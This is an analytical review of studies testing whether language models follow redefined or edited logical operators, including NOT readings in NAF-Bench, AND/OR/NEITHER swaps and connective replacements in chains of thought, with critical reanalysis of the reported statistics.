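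In another task, the models had to write down every rule they applied and the value of every variable after each step. Only four models completed any of the human-written programs without an error. Gemini scored 25% in all three versions under K rules, so the exchange of meanings did not lower its score there. Naming the rule at each step may have helped it apply the new meanings, but the programs it could finish were probably also the simplest. o3-mini fell from 19% to 3% on the same task, so writing out the rules does not always prevent a drop.

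All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may well do better, and lengthening the programs can make the benchmark harder for them.

### A follow-up in which unfamiliar symbols do more damage

On a simpler task with the same language and the same two kinds of change, Marinov and colleagues found the reverse order, with unfamiliar symbols lowering accuracy more than exchanged meanings. Models had to decide whether a program would run or stop with an error and, if it would stop, which rule it broke. This time each unfamiliar symbol was a single token. On human-written programs, the median drop in accuracy across all models and both notations was 19 points with exchanged meanings and 32 points with unfamiliar symbols.

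This seems to count against the association hypothesis, but the choice of errors explains much of it. Marinov and colleagues planted five kinds of error in the programs, in equal numbers:

| Error | Does its operator or keyword change meaning in the exchanged version? | Does it get an unfamiliar symbol? |
|---|---|---|
| Division by zero | yes, division trades with multiplication | yes |
| Remainder after dividing by zero | no | yes |
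| `break` outside a loop | no | yes |
| `continue` outside a loop | no | yes |
| Use of an undeclared variable | does not depend on one | does not depend on one |

Only division by zero tests whether a model can override an old meaning. In the exchanged version, the faulty line might be `a = (3045 * 0)`, where `*` means division. A model that reads `*` as multiplication will miss the error. Marinov and colleagues found that accuracy on division by zero fell in the exchanged version, which they attribute to a bias towards standard division.

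Under K rules, the strongest models' scores fell from 99% to between 77% and 81% when the operators' meanings were exchanged. A sixth of the programs contained a division by zero, so missing every one of those errors would lower the score by about 17 points, which is most of the drop. The overall scores don't show that the models missed them all, but they are consistent with models doing well except when an operator's old meaning leads to the wrong answer.

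The models differed much more with unfamiliar symbols. Under K rules, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, a reasoning model, fell from 99% to 98%, while Ministral 3 14B, without chain of thought, fell from 90% to 32%. Ministral seems to have relied on familiar words such as "break" to recognise the errors, without looking up the symbols that replaced them. Marinov and colleagues conclude that current models rely on what they learned in training instead of applying the rules. That fits Ministral without chain of thought, but it is too broad, because DeepSeek-Qwen's score fell by only one point when most of the operators and keywords became symbols it had to look up.

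### Four established readings of NOT

The exchanged rules don't change NOT, but logicians and programmers use NOT in several ways. In everyday negation, "not guilty" means that the person didn't do it. In a court that presumes innocence, a defendant is not guilty if nobody has proved guilt. Many logic programs, which are lists of facts and rules, use NOT in this second sense, so "not c" holds if nothing establishes c.

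Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, tested whether models can follow a particular reading of this kind of NOT. Their benchmark, NAF-Bench, uses programs that formal readings treat differently. Here is their small example in words:

```
a holds if b holds.
b holds if c does not hold.
c holds if d does not hold.
d holds if b does not hold.
Question: does a hold?
```

The last three rules form a loop with no consistent way to decide which of b, c and d hold. Suppose b holds. Then c must not hold, since that is the only way to get b. So d must hold, because otherwise c's rule would establish c. But d holds only if b does not, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that b doesn't hold leads to a contradiction in the same way.

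The four readings deal with this as follows:

| Reading | How it treats the program | Does a hold? |
|---|---|---|
| SLDNF | Tries to prove a, and counts "not c" as true if the attempt to prove c fails | The search goes round the loop forever |
| Well-founded | Allows a third value, "undefined", for statements that nothing settles | Undefined |
| Credulous | Accepts a if it holds in at least one consistent solution | No, since there are no solutions |
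| Skeptical | Accepts a if it holds in every consistent solution | Yes, since there is no solution in which it fails |

The skeptical "yes" is odd but correct, in the same way that every unicorn in an empty field is white.

A loop with an even number of NOTs behaves differently. If e holds when f doesn't, and f holds when e doesn't, there are two solutions, one with only e and one with only f. The credulous reading accepts e and the skeptical one rejects it. If a third statement holds whenever either e or f does, both of these readings accept it, but the well-founded reading leaves it undefined. Bao and colleagues used three solvers to compute the answers under all four readings, so the answer key doesn't depend on anyone's intuition about "not".

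### Separating the choice of reading from the rest of the task

The main set has 120 programs in four groups of 30. Programs in one group have no loops, and all four readings give the answer "yes". Programs in the other three groups have loops, and the readings give different answers. A model answers "definitely yes", "definitely no" or "cannot be determined". The last option is correct when a statement is undefined or the search never ends.

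Bao and colleagues used these programs in three conditions. In the first, the prompt specifies no reading, so the answers show which one the model uses by default. In the second, the prompt specifies a reading but the program has no loop, so the correct answer doesn't depend on the reading and any error must have another cause. In the third, the prompt specifies a reading and the program has a loop, so the correct answer does depend on the reading. The programs with and without loops have the same depth and width, so a drop in accuracy from the second condition to the third should reflect difficulty with the reading rather than the amount of text.

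The scores below are percentages of correct answers over all 120 programs when the prompt names a reading. The last two rows, calculated from the answer key, show the scores for always giving the same answer.

| Model | Credulous | Skeptical | Well-founded | SLDNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 98 | 81 | 100 |
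| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 72 | 61 | 74 | 59 |
| Llama3-8B | 62 | 67 | 36 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72 | 64 | 31 | 43 |
| Always "yes" | 75 | 75 | 25 | 25 |
| Always "cannot be determined" | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made no errors when the prompt named a reading. When it named none, the two models agreed with each other on all 120 programs. They answered "yes" when a statement held in every consistent solution, and "cannot be determined" when the solutions disagreed or there were none. This default is sensible but matches none of the four readings. It agrees with the credulous reading on half of the programs, with the skeptical reading on half, and with each of the other two on three quarters. To follow a named reading, both models therefore had to depart from their default on 30 to 60 programs, depending on the reading, and they did so every time. Neither the position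 hypothesis nor a fixed, learned meaning of "not" can explain this.

o4-mini's difficulty was narrower. On the well-founded reading it often recognised that the loop was undefined, but then treated a statement that depended on the loop as false, on the grounds that its only rule couldn't apply. It should have carried "undefined" forward. It had the right idea of the third value and applied it for one step too few.

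The three open models' scores of 31 to 74% look mediocre, and on each reading, either always answering "yes" or always answering "no" scores higher than all of them. But Qwen2.5-coder averages about 67% over the four readings, compared with 50% for always answering "yes", so it did adjust its answers somewhat to the reading named.

Two of the open models did much better on programs without loops, where the reading doesn't affect the answer. DeepSeek-R1 32B scored 81% on these programs and between 35% and 52% on the three groups with loops. Llama3-8B went from 78% to between 30% and 51%. Bao and colleagues infer that the weaker models fail where their default answer is wrong. But the answer to every program without a loop is "yes", so part of the drop may come from a preference for that answer. Always answering "yes" would score 100% without loops and 25%, 25% and 50% on the three groups with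 loops, and Llama3-8B's scores on those groups were similar, at 30%, 37% and 51%. Including loop-free programs whose answer is "no" would separate the two explanations.

Qwen2.5-coder showed no such drop, with 65% on programs without loops and 62 to 72% on the others. It may have had the opposite bias, towards answering "cannot be determined". When no reading was named, it gave that answer on 20 of the 30 programs without loops, where the correct answer follows directly from the rules. This bias would also help explain why it recognised 91% of the undefined items.

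DeepSeek-R1 scored low on the well-founded reading partly because of how it answered. On undefined items, its reasoning reached "undefined" about 80% of the time, but it ended with the matching option only 26% of the time. Sometimes it switched to a different conclusion, and sometimes it stated the conclusion in words that the scoring program missed.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

Under the skeptical reading, a model can answer correctly by accident when the rules contain an odd loop, as in the example above. The correct answer is "yes" because no consistent solution exists, but a model that doesn't notice the loop and just follows the rules forward will also answer "yes".

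Qwen2.5-coder got 23 of 30 such items right, but only one of its explanations stated that there was no consistent solution. Llama3-8B got 25 right, and none of its explanations stated this. Under the credulous reading, where the answer to the same 30 programs is "no", Qwen2.5-coder got three right and Llama3-8B got two. Bao and colleagues detected the statements by matching patterns in the text, so they may have missed some, but the drop in accuracy doesn't depend on the explanations. Asking about the same program under a reading that reverses the answer is a simple way to detect correct answers that were lucky in this way.

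Bao and colleagues also tested each combination of program and condition with the rules in four different orders, which makes no difference to the right answer in these programs. The answer changed at least once on 0% of combinations for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Claude Sonnet 5, 15% for o4-mini, and 54 to 67% for the open models. These figures count any change across four versions, so they should be higher than a flip rate for a single edit. Retelling the same program as a story about sensor alarms or audits changed the open models' answers on 23 to 41% of items. When a model's answer depends this much on irrelevant details, a single correct answer is poor evidence that it applied the reading it was told to use.

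The weaker models could often interpret rules that they failed to apply. On 44 programs under the well-founded reading, Bao and colleagues asked the open models only to translate the text into a formal program, which a solver then ran. Accuracy rose from 59% to 95% for Qwen2.5-coder, from 62% to 89% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 49% to 74% for Llama3-8B. PLSemanticsBench also found that models recognised rules more easily than they reasoned with them.

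Asking the models to state the reading and give every statement a value before answering also helped, raising Qwen2.5-coder to 82%. That prompt also explains how to treat a statement caught in a loop, so the models may have benefited more from a clearer definition than from checking their work. Additional training raised a small model, gemma-3-4b, from 41% to 91% on programs told as stories like those it had trained on. But its score on the same programs written with abstract propositions fell from 30 of 44 to 28, so it had evidently not learned a general meaning of "not".

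### How far the perfect scores reach

PLSemanticsBench requires a model to accept an arbitrary new meaning, such as plus meaning subtraction, while NAF-Bench tests four established readings of NOT. Computer scientists developed these readings decades ago, so a model can learn about them in training. When a prompt names the well-founded reading, a capable model can recall how it works. The perfect scores therefore show that Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol can go beyond the usual meaning and choose among learned ones as the prompt directs, but not that they can adopt a new one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% on short programs is better evidence that a model can adopt a new meaning.

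These results also come from programs of a single size. Bao and colleagues varied the size only for the open models, and it made little difference. Qwen2.5-coder's accuracy fell from 71% on the shallowest programs to 64% on the deepest, and the other two models' accuracy rose and fell without a clear trend. In a separate analysis, the type of loop mattered far more than the number of rules. Size could still matter for stronger models, because models that often fail on the basic loop have less accuracy to lose. The larger programs also mostly add rules that are easy to follow in sequence, while longer programs in PLSemanticsBench add more operators whose old meanings can interfere.

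A harder public version of NAF-Bench has 77 programs, some of which require a real search through possible solutions. The main score appears to be the share of programs on which a model is right under every reading. By this measure, Gemma4-31B scored 75.3%, DeepSeek-R1 32B 41.6%, Qwen2.5-coder 31.2% and Llama3-8B 2.6%, compared with 22.1% for a baseline that ignores the program. Gemma4-31B, the best of these open models, scored 100% on SLDNF and 98.7% on the well-founded reading, but 85.7% on the credulous and 77.9% on the skeptical. Only the last two readings can require a search, so its remaining errors may come more from failing to find solutions than from misunderstanding "not". Bao and colleagues list no scores for Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on this set. Testing them on it could show whether they keep to a specified reading when the reasoning becomes difficult.

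## Changing the operator in the question so that the right answer changes

NAF-Bench reverses the right answer by specifying a different reading of NOT. Swapping AND and OR, as in the alarm example, can also reverse it without changing what any word means. *RobustLR* (Sanyal, Liao and Ren, 2022) includes items of this kind. For example, if Charlie is tall, and Erin is kind if Charlie is "tall or round", then Erin is kind. Changing "or" to "and" makes the right answer "Unknown". Models of the time handled such edits inconsistently, even after training on similar problems, and had the most trouble with NOT.

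Writing these items by hand is slow. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) automated the work in *Beyond Surface Forms* so that they could edit existing benchmarks.

### How a program edits a puzzle

Suppose a shelf holds a red, a yellow and a blue book. The puzzle states that the blue book is to the right of the yellow book and that the red book is furthest right. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, translates these sentences into `blue > yellow` and `red = 3`, counting positions from the left. A program changes `>` to `<`, and a solver solves the new puzzle. Gemini then receives the new formula with the old sentence and changes the sentence as little as possible to match the formula, giving "The blue book is to the left of the yellow book."

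The same edit can leave the right answer alone or change it, depending on the question:

| Question | Answer before | Answer after | Kind of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which book is furthest right? | red | red | label-preserving |
| Which book is furthest left? | yellow | blue | label-altering |

Thatikonda and colleagues edited three benchmarks in this way. Yan and colleagues used FOLIO for translation into logic, but here the model must decide whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain given some premises. Logical Deduction contains ordering puzzles like the one about books, and AR-LSAT contains puzzles from the American law school admission test. FOLIO comes with formulas, so it needed no initial translation. Three annotators checked 90 of the rewritten sentences, and a majority accepted 89.

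In FOLIO, the program changed OR to AND, exchanged inclusive and exclusive OR, or deleted NOT. It never changed AND to OR, because AND in these premises often just lists the properties of a thing. In AR-LSAT, it made the same edits and also changed AND to OR. In Logical Deduction, the operators are comparisons, so it edited words such as "left" and "older". The Logical Deduction results show how well models follow a small change in a question, but they don't test connectives.

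### Steady accuracy and unsteady answers

In one experiment, the program made as many edits as each question allowed, one after another, without changing the right answer. The models' accuracy barely changed. With chain-of-thought prompting, Gemma3-27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, scored 81.2% on the original FOLIO questions, 82.1% after one edit, and 82.1% after two.

Individual answers were less steady. Thatikonda and colleagues measured this with the flip rate:

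flip rate = (answers that went from wrong to right + answers that went from right to wrong) / all edited questions

Of the 117 questions in the FOLIO set, 68 allowed one edit and 26 allowed two. After one edit, Gemma3-27B flipped its answer on 11 of the 68 (16%), six for the better and five for the worse. After two edits, it flipped its answer on seven of the 26 (27%), four for the better and three for the worse, so gains and losses almost cancelled out in both cases.

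For other models, accuracy looks steady partly because of how the paper calculates it. Every score covers all 117 questions, and a question that allows no second edit keeps its original answer. After two edits, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, fell from 88.0% to 84.6% overall, but by 15 points on the 26 edited questions, which account for all four lost answers. Phi-4-Mini, a small Microsoft model, also lost four answers.

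The flips are hard to attribute to the operators because exchanging one operator for another leaves the right answer the same. A model would keep its answer whether it ignored the exchange or followed it perfectly. A flip could therefore mean that the model responded to the new operator but reasoned badly from it, or that its answers vary anyway. Gemma3-1B's flip rate after one edit fell from 41% to 3% when it answered from 32 sampled attempts instead of one. The drop suggests a good deal of random variation, although a model this weak may simply have defaulted to one answer.

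The significance test is also inconclusive. The paper gives 5% as the smallest meaningful flip rate, but its p-values for Gemini 2.5 Flash are consistent with a test against 10%. Gemma3-27B's rates would not clearly exceed 10% after a correction for testing seven models.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was evaluated only on the label-preserving test. Its flip rates were 12% and 19% on FOLIO and under 1% on Logical Deduction, so its stability seems to depend more on the type of problem than on the number of edits.

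Thatikonda and colleagues scored the reasoning as well as the answer, using Gemini to judge Qwen3-4B's solutions to 24 AR-LSAT questions. After three edits, the number of right answers fell from 21 to 18, while the number of solutions whose reasoning supported the final answer fell further, from 21 to 15. These results are only suggestive because they come from one automated judge and 24 questions.

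### When the old answer becomes wrong

Label-altering edits change the right answer, so it is clear that a model should give the new one. The program found 69 such edits for 50 of the FOLIO questions and applied each separately. It found too few in AR-LSAT for a reliable estimate. Accuracy fell by 16 to 29 points for the four Gemma3 models, and by more than 20 for Llama3-8B and Qwen3-4B. The table also gives the retention rate, which is the share of edits after which a model still gave the old answer. The last column is half of each model's error rate on the edited questions.

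| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Retention rate | Half the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 54.0% | 26.7% | 36.2% | 36.7% |
| Gemma3-4B | 72.0% | 42.7% | 30.4% | 28.7% |
| Gemma3-12B | 74.0% | 58.0% | 29.0% | 21.0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 80.0% | 56.7% | 27.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 54.0% | 32.7% | 42.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 94.0% | 71.3% | 15.9% | 14.3% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 58.0% | 53.3% | 23.2% | 23.3% |

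Thatikonda and colleagues test whether retention exceeds 10%, and conclude that every model except Qwen3-4B falls back on original answers to some extent. But 10% is too low a threshold for FOLIO, where most of the retention could be ordinary error. FOLIO has three possible answers, so one of the two wrong answers to an edited question is the original one. If errors were split evenly between the two, retention would be half the error rate. The actual retention rates are at most about eight percentage points higher than that, or roughly six answers out of 69. This comparison is approximate because the paper averages accuracy by question but appears to calculate retention over all edits.

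The evidence is stronger on Logical Deduction, where retention ranged from 3% for Qwen3-4B to 24% for Gemma3-1B. Gemma3-27B's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 74.3%, and about half of its errors were the old answer. Some of these puzzles have seven objects with one option for each, so far fewer errors would match the old answer by chance. Qwen3-4B's accuracy barely changed (95.5% to 95.2%), so a model with 4 billion parameters can follow these edits.

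A model that keeps the original answer more often than chance may have overlooked the changed word, or it may have seen the benchmark in training and recalled the answer. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes a case that looks like recall. The answer to a math problem was 20 in the original and −1 in the rewritten version. The model correctly derived −1, rejected this because a number of feet can't be negative, and then wrote that 100 − |−1| = 20. The expression equals 99, so the 20 didn't come from the arithmetic. Models also repeated the original answer less often on newer benchmarks, as one would expect if recall played a part.

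However, recall does not always have much influence. *MemoReason* (2026) kept familiar names in documents but changed the numbers and dates, then checked how often a wrong answer matched the original fact. On average across reasoning questions, this happened only about 2 to 3% of the time for the four models tested.

Accuracy on FOLIO might also have dropped because the edited questions are harder. Thatikonda and colleagues compare the drop with the effect of single label-preserving edits, which changed accuracy by no more than six points in either direction. But this comparison can't rule out a difference in difficulty, because a label-preserving edit can affect a premise that has no bearing on the conclusion, whereas a label-altering edit has to affect one that does. Thatikonda and colleagues themselves suggest that Qwen3-4B's drop of 23 points may reflect difficulty with reasoning instead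 of retention. The same difficulty could explain much of Gemma3-27B's almost identical drop.

Which way the answer changes also matters. In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) added or removed whole premises and asked models to reconsider their conclusions. Qwen3-1.7B was always right when a new premise supported the conclusion, but always wrong when an edit removed the support or contradicted the conclusion. Changing "tall or round" to "tall and round" in a rule's condition also removes support, so a model that struggles to withdraw a conclusion would do badly on it even if it understood AND. Dhanda used only 20 or 30 problems per model and had the models choose a label without reasoning first. The study's scoring method is still worth copying, because it counts an old answer as retained only if the model originally got the question right, which avoids counting answers the model never gave.

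### The same statements under AND, OR and NEITHER

A model may handle AND well only because the task rewards the same choice whatever the operator. Junias and Pacheco (2026), in *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA*, provide a way to detect this. They took everyday questions, had GPT-4o-mini write plausible and implausible answers, and used a program to join the answers in pairs. The model chooses one of four pairs. When the question is where Sammy might go to be among people, these are correct options under each operator:

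| Operator | Correct option | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| AND | local events AND social venues | both plausible |
| OR | local events OR empty parks | at least one plausible |
| NEITHER/NOR | NEITHER quiet retreats NOR empty parks | both implausible |

A fourth condition varies the operators among the options of a single question. The table shows accuracy on the human-checked half of the test set, without demonstrations. Random guessing would score 25%.

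| Model | AND | OR | NEITHER/NOR | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 82.5% | 69.8% | 39.9% | 62.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 84.0% | 76.2% | 23.9% | 60.9% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 80.8% | 71.2% | 14.0% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.6% | 68.8% | 13.3% | 53.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 72.0% | 62.2% | 13.9% | 42.7% |

The design doesn't support Junias and Pacheco's description of the models as reasonably good at AND and moderately good at OR. Because only one option can be correct, the correct AND or OR option always contains more plausible statements than the others, and the correct NEITHER/NOR option always contains fewer. A model that ignored the operator and picked the most plausible pair would get every AND and OR question right and every NEITHER/NOR question wrong. The three open models come fairly close to this pattern, with scores on NEITHER/NOR well below chance, but Gemini-3-Flash-Preview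 must be using the operator at least some of the time.

Another experiment tested knowledge of the statements separately from use of the operator. LLaMA-3.1-8B judged 79% of individual statements correctly. When a program applied the operators to those judgements and chose among the options, accuracy rose from 13.9% to 46.8% on NEITHER/NOR and from 62.2% to 95.6% on OR, but fell slightly on AND, from 72.0% to 68.4%. So the model knew enough about the statements to do much better on NEITHER/NOR and OR than it did by itself. It also did poorly when told which statements were plausible and asked only whether they satisfied the operator. On OR it was right 51.6% of the time, about the same as guessing yes or no.

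The model's errors on AND often came from judging one statement and ignoring the other. When asked what happens when heat is applied to combustible materials, it chose "ignites rapidly AND melts into liquid", where only the first statement is a good answer. Under OR, it chose "melts into liquid OR burns without oxygen", even though another option included "ignites rapidly". Both statements it chose are poor answers, and the model seems to have picked them because they relate to heat. When asked where to buy a glass of wine, it chose "NEITHER licensed restaurant NOR home kitchen", even though a licensed restaurant is the obvious place to buy one.

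The NEITHER/NOR scores are less reliable than the others, because human checking found that only 73.6% of the labels for these items were right, compared with 89.2% for AND and 96.4% for OR. The format is also odd, since someone who asks where Sammy might go doesn't expect to hear two places where he wouldn't. People scored 70% on both OR and NEITHER/NOR, but on only ten questions each. These problems might explain a score of 60 or 70%, but they can't easily explain a score of 14%.

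Most of the models also had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning. Only LLaMA-3.1-8B was tested with chain-of-thought prompting, and its F1 score (a measure close to accuracy here) on NEITHER/NOR fell from 13.1 to 8.2. With three solved NEITHER/NOR examples in the prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B's F1 score fell from 13.4 to 10.7. Additional training (fine-tuning) on items of this type raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy to 89.6%, but the model may have learned how GPT-4o-mini writes implausible answers as well as what NEITHER means.

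### NOT as a cue for a negative answer

RoBERTa, an older model from 2019, also apparently treated the word "not" as a sign of a negative answer. In *Logical Negation Augmenting and Debiasing for Prompt-based Methods*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) asked it whether statements followed from some facts and rules or contradicted them. The two correct answers were almost equally common among statements containing "not", but RoBERTa labelled 64.6% of these statements as contradictions. It labelled 61.3% of statements without "not" as following from the facts.

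A model that associates NOT with "no" can answer correctly in a label-altering test without following the meaning of NOT. If the answer to "Is the ground wet?" is "yes", then the answer to "Is the ground not wet?" is "no", and the model will get it right. Double negation exposes this shortcut, because the answer to "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" is "yes" again.

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) tested both edits on 350 questions and counted a success when a model answered both the original and the edited question correctly. With a single NOT, success rates ranged from 92.3% to 99.1% across GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, so retention can have affected only a few questions. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell from 94.6% with a single NOT to 84.6% with a double one. This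 drop fits a weak form of the shortcut, but it also fits the simpler explanation that two negations are harder than one.

Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 handle nested negation. On a separate set of 50 questions about it, the model answered every version of a question correctly for 50% of the questions without reasoning and for 94% with a high level of reasoning.

When a model disagrees with a statement containing NOT, the reason can also be ambiguous. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) reports that open models disagreed with negated ethical statements such as "They should NOT rob the store" 80% of the time, and attributes this to models ignoring NOT. That explanation fits the open models' 71% rate of disagreement with the positive statements, but a model that took NOT as a cue to disagree would behave in much the same way. Commercial models wrongly disagreed with the negated statements far less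 often.

Leading models look worse on open-ended questions than on Gu and Chen's yes-or-no questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) changed questions such as "What is the capital of India?" to "What is not the capital of India?", so that almost any city other than New Delhi would be a right answer. When the original answer was correct, GPT-5.6 Luna changed it 48.0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 changed it 60.3% of the time. In the remaining cases, the models repeated their original answer, which was now wrong. Six open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

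Claude Sonnet 5 can process NOT, since it followed all four readings of the word without an error in NAF-Bench, where the instructions made the meaning of NOT central to the task. "What is not the capital of India?" is such an odd question that a helpful reader might take "not" for a typing mistake and answer "New Delhi". That explanation is less plausible for unfinished sentences like "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", where repeating the original answer, "association football player", makes the sentence false. Claude Sonnet 5 still repeated the original answer in 49% of such cases, and GPT-5.6 Luna in 56%.

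A model may also repeat its answer even though NOT had an effect. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that six open models gave to a right and a wrong completion of sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a". Adding the negation shifted the balance towards the newly correct completion in 95 to 98% of cases, but made it the more probable of the two in only 45 to 58%. A retention rate doesn't distinguish a shift that falls just short from no shift at all.

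## Replacing one connective while the model is reasoning

In the label-altering tests, experimenters changed the question before the model wrote anything, whereas Park and Lei, in *Where Reasoning Breaks*, changed the model's own chain of thought and left the question, and therefore the correct answer, the same. They let a model reason about a logic problem, always taking its most probable next word, until it wrote a connective. They then replaced that connective with another, let the model continue, and compared its final answer with its original one.

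The list of connectives has 127 words and phrases, including "therefore", "unless" and "meanwhile". It leaves out "and" and "or" because in ordinary prose they mostly just join phrases, so the experiment can't show whether a model distinguishes AND from OR.

### Where models are unsure what to write

Park and Lei chose connectives because they suspected that models are often unsure which one to write. They measured this with entropy, which is the model's uncertainty over the next word:

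H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

Here p(w) is the probability that the next word is w. Entropy is zero when one word is certain, and it rises as the probability spreads over more words. Park and Lei counted a point as uncertain if its entropy was above 1.0. With natural logarithms, an even choice between two words has an entropy of 0.69, and an even choice among three has an entropy of 1.10. They took these measurements on ZebraLogic puzzles, in which clues determine, for example, who lives in which house.

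| Model | Connectives above 1.0 | Other tokens above 1.0 | Connectives as a share of all tokens | Connectives as a share of the most uncertain 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 40.9% | 7.1% | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 56.8% | 23.0% | 6.7% | 13.5% |

Connectives are clearly over-represented among uncertain tokens. But more than three quarters of even the most uncertain 1% of tokens are not connectives, so Park and Lei exaggerate when they write that uncertainty is "predominantly concentrated at connective positions". The pattern also appears beyond these two small models. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that "however", "thus" and "because" were among the words with the highest average entropy when Qwen3-8B solved competition math problems.

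A model can have high entropy when choosing between "so" and "thus" even if it has already determined the logical step, so high entropy alone doesn't show what the model is uncertain about. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) separate three kinds of uncertainty: whether to write a connective (which for them includes formatting marks), which connective to write, and which other word to write instead of a connective. When a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model solved GSM8K problems, these made up about 20%, 18% and 62% of its average entropy, respectively.

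They also found that the choice of connective carried about 1.2 bits of information about the next ordinary word, slightly more than the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. So the choice affects what follows, but some of that information may be grammatical, since "because" and "for example" tend to lead into different kinds of words whatever the argument is.

### A quarter of the answers change

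On ZebraLogic, Park and Lei replaced one connective per chain with a random alternative. The outcomes were:

| Answer before | Answer after | Share of chains |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 23.4% |
| right | wrong | 16.3% |
| wrong | wrong | 50.5% |
| wrong | right | 9.8% |

Before the replacement, 39.7% of the answers were right: 23.4% stayed right afterwards and 16.3% became wrong. The replacement therefore turned 41.1% of the right answers wrong (16.3 / 39.7). It turned 16.3% of the wrong answers right (9.8 / 60.3), though the paper gives 16.2%, presumably from unrounded figures. In total, 26.1% of all answers flipped, and accuracy fell by 6.5 points to 33.2%.

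Park and Lei take the gap between 41.1% and 16.2% as evidence that many more connectives derail a chain than correct one. Part of the gap arises simply because fewer chains were right than wrong to begin with. Suppose a replacement only made the model try the puzzle again, with the same chance of success. On average, equal numbers of answers would then change in each direction. If 9.8% of all chains changed each way, 24.7% of the right chains would fail and 16.3% of the wrong ones would recover. Accuracy fell, so the replacements did do harm, but much of the 41.1% could come from puzzles on which the model's answer was unstable anyway.

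### "But" to "however"

To find out whether connectives are special, Park and Lei ran a second experiment on deductive problems from BIG-Bench Hard. They compared three kinds of replacement:

| Replacement | Right chains that went wrong |
|---|---|
| A connective with a random connective | 22.8% |
| A connective with another of the same class, such as "but" with "however" | 21.7% |
| Another uncertain word with a random token | 13.0% |

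The second row doesn't fit well with the idea that connectives direct the reasoning through their meaning. If they did, replacing "but" with "however" should cause far fewer failures than replacing it with "because". But choosing a substitute from the same class reduced the failure rate by only 1.1 points, which could easily be chance even with 1,000 chains in each group. It seems that any unexpected word at a sensitive point can change the course of the model's reasoning.

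Other studies also found that small changes with little or no logical content can alter an answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for single tokens in GPT-3.5's output where a different choice would have led to a different result. Some of these tokens were punctuation marks, and in one case the choice was between "that" and "who".

However, two connectives of the same class can mean very different things. Park and Lei's causal class contains both "because" and "therefore", which reverse the roles of premise and conclusion. In "The light is red because the door is open", the open door is the premise, but replacing "because" with "therefore" makes it the conclusion. "Before" and "after" also share a class, as do "if" and "unless", and "either" and "neither". Other pairs, such as "therefore" and "due to", don't fit the same sentence.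 The paper doesn't report how many of the same-class replacements were near-synonyms, so the 21.7% may combine harmless replacements with ones that reversed the argument. That weakens the case that the failures came from disturbance alone, but it doesn't show that meaning caused them. Showing that would require separate failure rates for near-synonyms and for opposites within a class.

The 13.0% is also hard to interpret because this comparison changed both the position and the kind of substitute. A random token is often nonsense, and a model may disregard nonsense more easily than a fluent but wrong connective. In an extreme example from *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted a passage about the American federal government and slavery into a model's solution to a problem about a two-digit number. The model wrote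 that the passage was about the Civil War, then returned to the problem.

### Do repairs come from a change of relation?

Park and Lei reply to the worry about near-synonyms by looking at the wrong chains that a replacement put right. They argue that these repairs came from changes of relation, such as replacing "therefore" with "for example", and not from changes of style. Their evidence is a table of the most successful changes between classes:

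| From | To | Wrong chains put right |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Instantiation ("for example") | 38.6% |
| Causal | Analogy ("similarly") | 32.9% |
| Causal | Condition ("unless") | 27.2% |
| Causal | Contrast ("but") | 26.9% |

They add that 61.0% of all repairs between classes began with a causal connective. They interpret this to mean that the model had committed to a conclusion too early, and that the new word led it to do something else first.

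This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The most serious gap is that the paper gives no repair rate for replacements *within* a class. If replacing "therefore" with "thus" also repaired a third of the wrong chains, the change of relation would not explain the repairs. Most repairs involved a change of class, but chance alone could produce that. Only 21 of the 127 listed connectives are causal, so a random substitute for "therefore" would come from another class about five times in six. The 61.0% may just mean that causal words were replaced most often, and the paper doesn't report how often they were.

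Picking out the top four changes can also make them look better than they are. Ten classes allow 90 changes from one class to another. A rate of 38.6% requires at least 44 attempts (17 repairs out of 44). If every change of class had 44 attempts and a true repair rate of 25%, the highest of the 90 observed rates would be around 40% by luck. If the true rate were 16%, as on ZebraLogic, luck would be an unlikely explanation. The paper doesn't give the average repair rate on BIG-Bench Hard, which would show which case is closer. It is harder to dismiss the fact that all four changes begin with a causal word, unless few of the other classes had enough attempts to be listed.

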